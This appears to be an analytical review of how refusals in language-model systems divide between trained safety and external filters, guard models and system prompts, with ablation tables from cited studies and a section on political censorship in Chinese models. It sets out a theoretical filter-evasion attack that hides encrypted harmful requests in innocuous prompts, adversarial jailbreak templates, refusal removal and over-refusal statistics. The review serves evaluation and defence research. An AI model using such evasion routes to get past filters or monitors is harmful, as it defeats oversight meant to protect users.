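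By this test, a default system prompt belongs to deployment even if the developer ships it in the same folder as the weights. Its effect still depends on how well the model was trained to obey it. A tester can measure the combined effect of the prompt and that training by running the model with and without the prompt. If the model refuses 90 of 100 requests with the prompt and 60 without it, the prompt adds 30 refusals for that model. The same prompt might add only five for a model that was trained less well to follow system prompts.

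A changed chat template is different because it may make a model refuse less often even though the weights still contain the refusals. Restoring the original template would bring them back, so they count as trained. A template can also contain written instructions. *Qwen3Guard* describes one that includes the instruction to act as a safety classifier. If a chat model's template included a sentence forbidding some subject, that sentence would be a system prompt stored in another file, and its effects would count as part of deployment.

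A guard model released beside the main model is a filter, although it has trained weights and anyone can download it. The main model gives the same answers whether or not someone runs the guard model. If a user talks to the guard model directly, its refusals come from its own safety training. OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot but tested it as one in case people do. On OpenAI's harder test conversations, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gave unsafe answers 32.6% of the time in its worst category, close to the 30.8% for gpt-oss-120b.

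A host can also alter a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each token, while it generates an answer. Increasing some of them might make a refusal more likely. This change belongs to deployment because the downloaded weights don't include it, but it isn't a filter, since the model writes the refusal itself. François and colleagues class a related method, called circuit breakers, as a way of tuning the model. It alters the model's internal representations of harmful content. If a developer releases weights tuned this way, every downloaded copy has the change, and it counts as trained safety.

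### What an external filter cannot guarantee

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can reliably recognise harmful prompts. In its main theorem, which covers input filters for an untrusted model, the filter's builder can send the model prompts and study its answers, but the finished filter has no full access to the weights. The filter must also run much faster than the model, on the reasoning that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it and would itself need to be made safe. It must accept nearly all ordinary prompts, because otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

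The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The version that Ball and colleagues use starts with a number r, squares it t times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, there is no known way to skip ahead, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who chose the primes has a shortcut. Take the primes 3 and 11, so that n is 33, and square the number 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. The person who knows the primes can instead subtract one from each and multiply the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. Dividing 2^10, or 1,024, by 20 leaves a remainder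 of 4, and 2^4 gives the solution, 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large t, the shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The attacker then generates an ordinary-looking prompt, using the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers that normally decide which token comes next. A specially constructed model can recover the puzzle and the encrypted request from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

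Ball and colleagues also prove results for other settings. If the model holds a secret key that works with the attacker's encryption, even a filter slower than the model fails, as long as it can't break the encryption. An output filter with more computing power than the model can also fail, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to judge. They accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as in the case of the bank email, where a filter could read the finished message.

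Ball and colleagues conclude from these theorems that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This is broader than what they prove, which is that there are models that no such filter can secure. They acknowledge that the model in the main proof may be contrived, but argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that seemed artificial until attackers used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

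The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is little help in judging how well filters work in ordinary use. A filter that catches 57 of a model's 60 harmful answers, as in the earlier example, prevents most of the harm, even if someone could construct another model that defeats it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model, but only testing can show the failure rate for a particular model.

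Whoever hosts an open-weight model can also inspect its activations as it runs. In the main construction, the model has to decrypt the harmful request before answering it, so a monitor reading the activations might detect the request at that point without solving the puzzle itself. The theorem doesn't cover such monitors, so it neither rules them out nor shows that they would work.

### Who is expected to supply the filters

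François and colleagues point out that most closed models that companies offer through an API come with built-in filters. Someone who builds an application on an open-weight model often has to choose, connect and maintain them. The tools overlap and often don't work together, and most of the filters they surveyed handle only English. François and colleagues regard safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model, and say application developers are often the last link in putting safety policies into practice.

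OpenAI divides the work in a similar way. Each developer who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard chooses the policy and decides how, if at all, to use the labels. OpenAI also trained both this model and gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy, which lets a host set limits that an application developer can't easily override.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA and Microsoft published a list of the risks companies take on when they deploy open-weight models, with tests to measure them. Scale AI used further training to reduce four of these risks in NVIDIA's Nemotron models themselves. It gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency whose network is cut off from the internet. The analyst asks for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. A filter that runs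 only as an online service couldn't check either request. The agency could install a downloaded guard model, but someone there would have to set it up and write or choose its policy.

François and colleagues find that where regulation is still unsettled, reputational risk is often a key reason companies add safeguards. This motive is much weaker for someone running a private copy anonymously, who would have to install a filter against their own requests. For deliberate misuse, the safety training in the weights is therefore usually the only safeguard left.

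## What it means to credit a refusal to training or to a filter

A filter caused a refusal only if the model would have complied without the filter. If the model would have declined the bank email anyway, the filter did not cause the refusal, even if the user saw the filter's message. Testing this requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes.

### Four versions of one system

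Let U(T,F) be a system's unsafe rate, where T is 1 if the model has had safety training and 0 if it hasn't, and F is 1 if the filter is on and 0 if it is off. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | U(0,0) = 80% | U(0,1) = 10% |
| Safety training | U(1,0) = 25% | U(1,1) = 5% |

Training and the filter together lower the unsafe rate by 75 percentage points. The share credited to training depends on whether the filter is already in place. Training lowers the rate from 80% to 25% (55 points) without the filter, but from 10% to 5% (5 points) with it. The filter's share likewise depends on training, since the filter lowers the rate by 70 points for the untrained model and by 20 for the trained one.

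One way to divide the 75 points is to average over the two orders in which someone could add the safeguards:

training = (55 + 5) ÷ 2 = 30 points

filter = (70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45 points

These shares, which game theorists call Shapley values, always add up to the total. But giving both orders equal weight is a convention, and few practical decisions depend on the average. Someone who wants to know what training does for a downloaded copy needs the 55-point figure, and a company deciding whether to pay for a filter on a trained model needs the 20-point figure.

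The filter's measured effect also depends on whether results are given in points or proportions. The filter removes 70 of the untrained model's 80 points, or 88%, and 20 of the trained model's 25, or 80%. By proportion, it works almost as well on the trained model, although it prevents far fewer harmful answers there.

### Overlap and pre-emption

Suppose the invented test has 100 requests, the system always treats a given request the same way, and neither safeguard ever makes an answer worse. The four rates then determine how many requests each safeguard can stop.

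| What would stop a harmful answer | Requests |
|---|---|
| Nothing needed, since even the untrained model answers safely | 20 |
| Either training or the filter alone | 50 |
| Only the filter | 20 |
| Only training | 5 |
| Neither | 5 |

Either safeguard alone would stop the 50 requests in the overlap. If a tester removes only the filter, the model still refuses all 50, and if the tester removes only the training, the filter still catches them. A tester who removes one safeguard at a time therefore credits neither with stopping these requests, although all 50 would get harmful answers if both were removed.

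A service's log attributes a refusal to training or to a filter only because one acts before the other. With an input filter, the log shows 70 blocks and 5 refusals by the model. With an equally accurate output filter that lets refusals through, it shows 20 blocks and 55 refusals by the model. The weights and the final unsafe rate are the same in both cases. The counts differ because the input filter acts before the model and so hides what the model would have said.

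Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how much an input filter can hide. Their filter protected a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using Jev, a model that returns a probability in answer to a question such as whether a prompt is harmful. They also saved the small model's unfiltered answer to every prompt, so they knew how it would have answered the ones Jev blocked.

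| Outcome for 720 harmful prompts | Model alone | Behind the input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the prompt | 0 | 698 |
| Model declined | 193 | 5 |
| Model answered | 527 | 17 |

The filter blocked 698 prompts, but the model would have declined 188 of them without it, so the filter changed the outcome for 510. Those 188 appear only as blocks in the filtered results, so from those results alone the model seems to decline almost nothing. On 250 harmless prompts, the model alone declined 3 and the filter blocked another 24, so most of the over-refusal came from the filter.

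Not all of the 510 prompts represent a harmful answer prevented. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it was empty or contained one of 14 phrases, and counted everything else as answered. One of the researchers read 40 of the "answered" cases and found that 6 were safe. The model's name also lacks the "Instruct" label that marks Qwen's assistant models, so it matches the purely pretrained version. If the researchers ran that version, its 193 refusals probably had little to do with safety training.

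An output filter checks an answer after the model has written it, so its operator can compare each block with the answer itself. In another configuration, prompts with middling scores went to the model and Jev reviewed the answers. Jev blocked 13 of the 79 answers, and the researcher who read the blocked ones judged 7 harmful and 6 safe.

Testers who can't switch off an input filter can at least record when it acts. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) describes a request to OpenAI's o4-mini that Microsoft's filter blocked before the model produced anything. The audit scored this as a refusal but also flagged that the provider's filter had acted. The flag doesn't show whether o4-mini would have refused too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) assumes that error messages and stock replies come from filters and that all other refusals come from fine-tuning. Even if all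 those labels are right, the filter may have blocked many requests that the model would have refused.

### A test with all four cells

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested all four versions of a real system in *WildGuard*. They used Tulu-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, and a copy with additional safety training, and tested each without a filter and with several guard models that checked both prompts and answers. The test had 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts and 250 harmless prompts in a similar style, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer complied or refused. The table gives attack success rates, with over-refusal rates in brackets.

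| | No filter | WildGuard | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 | 79.8% (0.0%) | 2.4% (0.4%) | 53.1% (0.8%) |
| Tulu-2 with added safety training | 2.3% (1.2%) | 0.7% (1.7%) | 1.9% (1.6%) |

WildGuard and the added training are almost perfect substitutes here. Either one alone removes more than 77 points, and adding the other removes less than 2 more. Averaging over both orders of adding them credits each with about 40 points. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, the same calculation credits training with 64 points and the filter with 14. The training is the same in both comparisons, but its share is larger in the second because Llama Guard 2 is the weaker filter. A claim like "training accounts for half of this system's safety" therefore holds only for a particular filter and test.

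The results for WildGuard and the added training probably overstate how well both work. The researchers trained Tulu-2 on the same collection that supplied the test prompts, and much of WildGuard's training data came from the same method of generating prompts. The model in the untrained row is an ordinary assistant that already resisted about a fifth of the attacks, so the experiment measures only the effect of the added training.

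The fourth cell has to be measured, because calculating it from the other three assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the reasoning behind layered safety with five independent techniques that each fail 1% of the time, which would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. In the Tulu-2 test, 2.9% of the originally successful attacks still succeeded after training alone, and 3.0% still succeeded with WildGuard alone. If these failures were independent, attacks would succeed against both safeguards 0.07% of the time. The measured rate was 0.7%, ten times as high.

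Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that face the same requests:

both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are unrelated. In the invented case, the rates are 25% and 10%. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail on 2.5% of requests. They both fail on 5%, which gives a correlation of about 0.19. Some of this correlation comes from the requests rather than the safeguards, because 20 of the requests never produce a harmful answer. Among the other 80, the correlation is about 0.15.

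Request difficulty mattered in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments too. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, which they chose partly because its safety training is weak, since they could learn little about joint failures from safeguards that never fail. Allowing for the difficulty of each request removed 71% of the association between the safeguards other than the guard model. Measuring U(1,1) directly is safer than calculating it, because predictions based on tests of each safeguard alone can be wrong. When Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the assembled system's performance this way, the predicted attack success rate was too low in every comparison precise enough to show the direction of the error, and the predicted over-refusal rate was 60% when the measured rate was 83%.

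How much credit a filter should get also depends on the attacker. Vicuna's guard model cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3% against one automated attacker, but another attacker succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. All four cells should therefore use the same requests, because if an attacker adapts to each version of the system, the differences between cells partly measure how well the attacker adapted.

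### How DeepSeek's filter works

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the filter, or "risk control system", on DeepSeek's own service. After each round of conversation, a program checks the user's message against a list of keywords common in ethical and safety topics. If there is a match, the program sends the message and R1's answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with written instructions for reviewing them. V3 analyses the answer and lists the numbers of any standards it violates, or −1 if there are none. The service uses this review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

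There are eleven standards. The bank email would violate the one on illegal activity, which names online fraud, but V3 would receive the answer only if the request contained a listed keyword. Some standards have little to do with serious harm. They forbid predicting lottery numbers or a stock market crash, mocking people, and promising services the assistant can't perform, such as sending an email. Another requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. A retraction therefore isn't always a safety measure in the usual sense.

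This filter depends on V3's trained weights, not R1's. DeepSeek published the review instructions and recommends that other hosts build something similar. The review begins after R1 has answered, so the filter doesn't prevent R1 from answering. DeepSeek could compare each retraction with the answer R1 gave, but it has published only totals.

### R1 with and without the filter

DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 risky subjects and translated them into English, for 1,120 in all. GPT-4o labeled an answer "safe" if it addressed the question while pointing out the risks, "unsafe" if it broke ethical or safety standards, and "rejection" if it was either a refusal by the model or an automatic message from a filter. DeepSeek considers a safe answer better than a rejection because the safe answer can warn the user.

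For a harder test, DeepSeek randomly combined these questions with 2,232 adversarial templates. The share of safe answers in the table is 100% minus the other two shares.

| Test and system | Unsafe | Rejected | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| Plain questions, R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| Plain questions, V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| Plain questions, V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 69.3% |
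| Adversarial, R1 | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial, R1 with filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, V3 | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| Adversarial, V3 with filter | 2.3% | 46.5% | 51.2% |

On the plain questions, the filter lowered R1's unsafe rate by 16.7 points but raised rejections by 21.7, because safe answers also fell by 5 points. If R1's answers were the same in both runs, nearly a quarter of those the filter retracted were safe. The effect was largest for questions about illegal activity, where the unsafe rate fell from 28.9% to 6.6% and safe answers fell by 8.2 points. All the questions concern risky subjects, so the test doesn't measure how often the filter interferes with ordinary requests.

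Under adversarial prompts, R1's weights provided very little protection and the filter provided nearly all of it. The filter also hid a large difference between the two models, which DeepSeek trained from the same pretrained model. Their unsafe rates were 49.5 points apart without the filter and 2 points apart with it.

Filtered R1 gave fewer unsafe answers to adversarial prompts than to plain ones, probably because the adversarial templates add text, which makes a keyword match more likely and so sends more answers to V3 for review. DeepSeek also revised the judge's instructions for the adversarial test, so the two tests are not strictly comparable.

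DeepSeek then tested R1 and V3 in 50 languages, using 9,330 translated questions. A safe answer earned 5 points, a rejection 4 and an unsafe answer none. The filter raised R1's score from 74.2% to 85.9% of the possible points, and V3's from 75.3% to 86.5%. A system that rejected every question would score 80%, more than either model scored without the filter.

On HarmBench, the filter's apparent value depends on whether the judge receives R1's written reasoning.

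| HarmBench safety score | Without filter | With filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning included | 35.0% | 89.3% | 54.3 points |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0% | 96.3% | 38.3 points |
| V3 | 67.0% | 96.0% | 29.0 points |

DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a well-known song, which R1 supplied. Supplying lyrics is a different kind of failure from helping someone commit fraud, but both lower the score. The filter's eleven standards don't include copyright by name, though the one on local laws may cover it.

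### What DeepSeek's comparison leaves open

Every version of R1 in these tests has had safety training. On the plain questions, DeepSeek measured an unsafe rate of 25.2% without the filter, U(1,0), and 8.5% with it, U(1,1). This is good evidence that the filter lowers the trained model's unsafe rate by 16.7 points on this test, but the published figures don't determine the effect of training. If an untrained R1 had unsafe rates of 30% without the filter and 9% with it, training's average share would be about 3 points. If the rates were 95% and 12%, it would be about 37 points.

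The public benchmarks give an even less complete comparison. DeepSeek reports an average safety score of 95.0% for R1 across six benchmarks, and 85.9% for the "pure model" without the filter. Only HarmBench has a separate score without the filter, so the lower average uses that score and leaves the other five unchanged.

Four of those five scores came from HELM, the Stanford platform behind the tests Kaiyom and colleagues assembled. If HELM tested R1 through a service with DeepSeek's filter, 85.9% isn't the bare model's average. If it tested an unfiltered copy, 95.0% isn't the filtered system's average. Both averages are right only if the filter doesn't change the scores on the other benchmarks.

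On the public benchmarks, DeepSeek also counted a filter's automatic refusals as safe answers. This is reasonable for estimating how often users receive harmful text, but it hides cases where the filter replaced a safe answer with a rejection. The three labels DeepSeek used for its own questions show that this sometimes happened.

DeepSeek scored other companies' models with whatever filters their makers applied, which further complicates comparisons with them. OpenAI's o1 rejected 50.4% of the plain questions, and DeepSeek said this was "presumably" due to a filter. On the adversarial test, o1 rejected 79.8%, and DeepSeek concluded, without that qualification, that o1 and R1 rely more heavily on filters than the other models do.

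For R1, there is strong evidence that the filter caused most of the rejections, since they rose from 1.9% to 87.3% when it was on. DeepSeek had no such comparison for o1. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to apply a written safety policy, which could also make them refuse often. The "rejection" label includes both filtered responses and refusals by the model itself, so we can't tell from o1's rejection rate whether training or a filter was responsible.

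DeepSeek's own results only partly support its argument that open models are more vulnerable to adversarial prompts because local copies have no filter. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 29.7%, about the same as GPT-4o's 30.4%. If Qwen ran without a filter, as DeepSeek's explanation implies, the missing filter can't be the main reason R1's unsafe rate reached 85.9%. The difference between Qwen and R1 would have to come mostly from their weights.

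### Llama Guard and the Llama 3 models

Meta published a similar comparison in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* tests the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, alone and with the guard model Llama Guard 3. Meta gives the results as changes relative to the model alone.

| Position of Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe answers, English | Over-refusals, English | Unsafe answers, French | Over-refusals, French |
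|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | −76% | +95% | −38% | +27% |
| Output filter | −75% | +25% | −45% | +4% |
| Both | −86% | +102% | −59% | +29% |

The two filters overlap heavily. Of every 100 unsafe English answers, both filters would stop about 65, only the input filter would stop 11, and only the output filter would stop 10. Together they would stop 86, while independent filters with the same success rates would stop 94. The overlap isn't surprising, since one guard model did both jobs. The output filter could be credited with stopping 75 answers or 10, depending on whether the input filter was already running.

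The output filter caused far fewer over-refusals than the input filter, probably because a suspicious question can have a harmless answer, and only the output filter checks the answer. Llama Guard worked less well in languages other than English. With both filters on, the reduction in unsafe answers ranged from 48% in Italian to 86% in English.

The importance of a relative change depends on the starting rate. An 86% reduction could take an unsafe rate from 50% to 7% or from 5% to 0.7%. Doubling the over-refusal rate matters much more if it starts at 20% than if it starts at 1%. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) gives some absolute figures for requests about cybersecurity. Llama Guard wrongly blocked 2% of borderline requests as an output filter and 10% when it also checked inputs. With both filters on, unsafe answers to requests for help with cybercrime fell by 50.4% for the 405-billion-parameter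 model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

As in DeepSeek's tests, every version of the model had safety training, so these results measure only the filter's effect. Even switching one safeguard at a time would not separate their effects as cleanly as the four-cell table implies, because Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on data it had collected for Llama 3's safety training. If those data lacked examples of some kind of fraud, the model and the filter might both miss it. Changing the data could then alter both safeguards at once.

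### A grid of prompts and filters

System prompts are a third safeguard, so a full test needs eight cells instead of four. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested 48 combinations of system prompt and filter setting on one fixed model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. The system prompt included some, all or none of four safety instructions, and the filter had three settings. The test prompts were 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of exchanges that a classifier labelled harmful in six of the combinations.

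| Safety instructions | Filter setting | Malicious code | Jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48% | 98% | 42% |
| None | "Mild" | 44% | 90% | 22% |
| None | "Strict" | 38% | 90% | 32% |
| All four | None | 50% | 96% | 32% |
| All four | "Mild" | 40% | 90% | 22% |
| All four | "Strict" | 44% | 94% | 24% |

A grid like this can show how safeguards interact, for example whether a system prompt helps only when the filter is off. But 50 requests are too few to detect small effects. A measured rate of 48% is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 61%. The "strict" setting lowered the malicious-code rate by 10 points when there were no safety instructions and raised it by 2 when there was one instruction against jailbreaks, but both changes could be due to chance.

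The names of the filter settings are also misleading. The "mild" filter replaced an answer if the classifier gave at least a 50% probability of harm, while the "strict" filter required at least 80%, so the "strict" filter should block fewer answers.

More seriously, the same classifier served as both filter and judge, as Abdulkadir acknowledges. Under the "mild" setting, the filter replaced every answer that scored 50% or higher with a stock refusal. If the judge used the same threshold, the 45 jailbreaks it still counted as successful must all have been stock refusals. This could happen because the classifier rates the prompt and answer together, and a harmful prompt may raise the score even when the answer is a refusal. In that case, the 90% figure is almost useless for estimating how many users would have received harmful text.

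Even with more requests and an independent judge, the grid could compare only deployment measures, because the weights are the same in all 48 combinations. Every result therefore belongs in the safety-training row of the four-cell table.

### Why an untrained comparison is rare

To fill the other row, a tester needs a model that differs from the released one only in lacking safety training. Developers seldom have a reason to make one. Meta mixed safety and helpfulness examples in the same fine-tuning, and DeepSeek applied R1's safety and helpfulness rewards in the same steps. To make such a model, either company would have to repeat part of post-training without the safety data, keeping the rest as similar as possible, because there was no separate final safety stage to skip.

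Meta trained versions of Llama 3 with different proportions of safety data and found that the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. These versions helped in choosing a balance between unsafe answers and over-refusals. They show the effect of more or less safety training, but Meta's published results don't combine them with the filter settings.

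The pretrained model is easier to obtain but is a poor comparison because it lacks all post-training, including instruction tuning. It might fail to give a harmful answer because it misunderstands the request. It may also produce refusals learned from web pages.

Releasing a capable assistant that had never learned to refuse would also be risky. Outsiders can try to remove refusals from a finished model, but the result may differ from a model that never had safety training, because the removal may miss some effects of that training and damage unrelated abilities.

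Open training data allows a closer comparison. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed the refusals from the data used to train Tulu-2, then added different selections of safety examples. The resulting models behaved very differently on adversarial prompts.

| Safety examples added | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless, direct and adversarial | 1.7% | 1.6% |
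| Harmful only, direct and adversarial | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful and harmless, direct only | 57.5% | 1.2% |

All three models had safety training, so T would be 1 for each. That value does not show which examples were used in training, and the choice of examples changed the attack success rate by as much as 57 points in this experiment. A claim about what safety training contributes therefore has to specify the training as well as the filter.

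*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) uses another matched series, seven released same-size versions of SmolLM2-1.7B that differ in how their makers filtered and supplemented the safety data during pretraining. A tester could run each version with and without the same filter and compare the results directly, though only for a model about a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

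## Political content restrictions in downloaded models and in their makers' services

DeepSeek's R1 tends to avoid factual questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but many models made outside China readily answer them. Outsiders can therefore compare R1 with capable assistants that don't avoid the topic. They have few such assistants to compare for requests like the bank email, because most developers train their models to refuse help with fraud. R1's avoidance isn't common to all assistants, but it could come from the model's weights, from DeepSeek's service or from both.

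### Shared and provider-specific restrictions

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) distinguish "global censorship", where R1 and a set of reference models all refuse, from "local censorship", where R1 restricts a subject that the others discuss. Refusing to write the bank email is a shared restriction, while only certain providers' models refuse to summarise the Tiananmen protests. The latter refusal is a content restriction because the subject is factual and lawful to discuss in most countries.

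A model may restrict a politically sensitive prompt because of ordinary safety training rather than political censorship. Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high restricted about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful in a Chinese setting. A tester who ran only R1 on this collection would mistake a lot of ordinary safety training for political censorship.

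The classification also depends on the reference models, which were American. If they had been Chinese, R1's stock answers on Taiwan might have counted as shared. Some political caution is common to both countries' models. On *Model Audit*, a website that accompanies research on state media, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of questions about governments and their leaders, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. The refusals often cited a policy of non-interference when the question was about leaders outside China.

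Chinese law gives developers a reason to restrict political subjects but doesn't specify where in the system to do so. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. Companies must use lawful training data, pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, screen out illegal content, and retrain their models to prevent it. A company could therefore comply through its data, its safety training, its filters or all three.

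### Refusals, scripts and slanted answers

Besides refusing, a restricted model can recite a stock statement or write a fluent answer that leaves out or denies the main facts. In an answer to Pan and Xu, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A false answer like this could come from a restriction or from gaps in what the model learned.

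Counting only refusals can make a heavily restricted model look unrestricted. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) asked four of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models 16 pointed questions in Chinese. Another language model scored the slant of each answer from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refused | Average slant of the other answers |
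|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

The same models scored about 1 on matching questions about Western countries, such as the shootings at Kent State University. With only 16 questions, a 25% refusal rate is four answers, so the rise and fall in refusals could be partly chance. Frank also found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters. Still, the newest models didn't become open about these subjects when they stopped refusing. US government tests of Chinese models likewise score both refusals and official narratives.

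### How *R1dacted* selected its questions

Naseh and colleagues began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that China Digital Times, an independent news organisation, had archived. They drew up 96 categories of people, events and subjects from these articles. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these categories, and the researchers also searched two collections of about 85 million Twitter and Reddit posts each for clear English questions about China.

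They then removed every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, which was meant to exclude restrictions that R1 shares with other models. Finally, they put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only those it restricted. This left about 10,030 questions, nearly 90% of them from Reddit and Twitter.

R1 gave a scripted answer to 97.3% of these questions and refused 2.7%. In both cases it skipped the written reasoning that normally comes before its answers. In a typical scripted answer, to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 stated that Taiwan has always been part of China and predicted reunification under the Communist Party.

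The researchers put the same questions to other models.

| Model | How the researchers reached it | Share of the 10,030 questions restricted |
|---|---|---|
| R1, in English | Not stated | 100%, by selection |
| R1, in Chinese translation | Not stated | 99.6% |
| R1, in Korean translation | Not stated | 81.3% |
| R1, in Farsi translation | Not stated | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure | 13.4% |
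| Six models distilled from R1 | The researchers' own hardware | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | A local copy | 0.13% (13 clear refusals) |

The researchers discarded every question that R1 answered in English, so its 100% restriction rate in English isn't a finding. This selection also skews the comparison between English and the other languages, because the set contains no questions that R1 restricts only in Chinese, Korean or Farsi.

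Selection could also have exaggerated R1's consistency. Suppose R1 restricts a certain question half the time. If it happens to do so on the day of the test, the question enters the collection and looks like one that R1 always restricts. The Chinese translations are a partial check on this problem. If many questions had got in by luck, R1 should have answered a good number of them when asked again in Chinese, but it answered fewer than 1 in 200. (A stronger tendency to restrict in Chinese could hide some of the luck.)

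A better estimate comes from 2,880 fresh questions, 30 for each of 96 categories, which the researchers didn't select based on R1's answers. R1 restricted all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in another 20. The lowest rates included 77% for the Dalai Lama and 67% for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced collectivisation that led to a famine. If no category fell below 67%, the average was at least 95%. However, every category came from material about Chinese censorship, and the fresh questions included no neutral ones about China for comparison. The researchers also don't report screening the fresh questions for shared restrictions.

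### Whether the restrictions are in R1's weights

Naseh and colleagues say that R1's restrictions are in the model people download, and that they ran all their experiments on released open-weight models. They describe the hardware for the distilled models and name Azure as the host for V3, but they don't say where they ran R1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for the one to four graphics processors they used for the distilled models. If they reached R1 through a company's service, that company's filter or system prompt could have affected the answers.

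Two of their results make a filter an unlikely explanation for most of the scripts. When they asked R1 to summarise or translate the 1,965 censored articles and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, they found no restrictions. A keyword filter would have found the same names and events in those texts as in the direct questions. The scripts also vary with the question, whereas a simple filter would be more likely to return one fixed message. A system prompt that forbade certain subjects could still produce tailored scripts, so the evidence that the scripts come from the trained weights isn't conclusive.

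The result for V3 needs similar care because Azure's default filters may have been on. These filters don't write statements in support of Chinese policy, so V3's 1,296 scripts almost certainly came from the model. A filter might have caused some of the 48 refusals, and it could also have prevented some scripts if it blocked violent-sounding questions before they reached V3.

QwQ-32B is the paper's clearest case of restrictions that depend on the service. The local copy clearly refused only 13 questions, mostly about Tiananmen, but Naseh and colleagues found the same model much stricter on its official website. They give no figure for the website, so the size of the difference is unknown. Network traffic from Alibaba's and DeepSeek's chat services also contains signs of blocking outside the model. The researchers report only clear refusals for QwQ, so the local copy may have given slanted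 answers that they didn't count.

The evidence better supports the view that both R1's weights and DeepSeek's app restrict political subjects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the app that interrupt or overwrite answers, and restrictions in the weights that other developers have reduced by further training.

### Thirty training examples

Naseh and colleagues also tested how much training it takes to create such a restriction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 0 to 30 of R1's restricted answers about Taiwan, then asked each resulting model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

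With 30 added examples, the model restricted 191 of the 200, or 95.5%. With ten examples it restricted 82%, and with ten identically worded plain refusals it restricted 98.5%, perhaps because a model can easily memorise one fixed sentence. The added examples had little effect on the model's measured abilities. With 30 examples, its score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 84.6% to 81.2%, and its score on difficult science questions rose from 41.9% to 43.4%.

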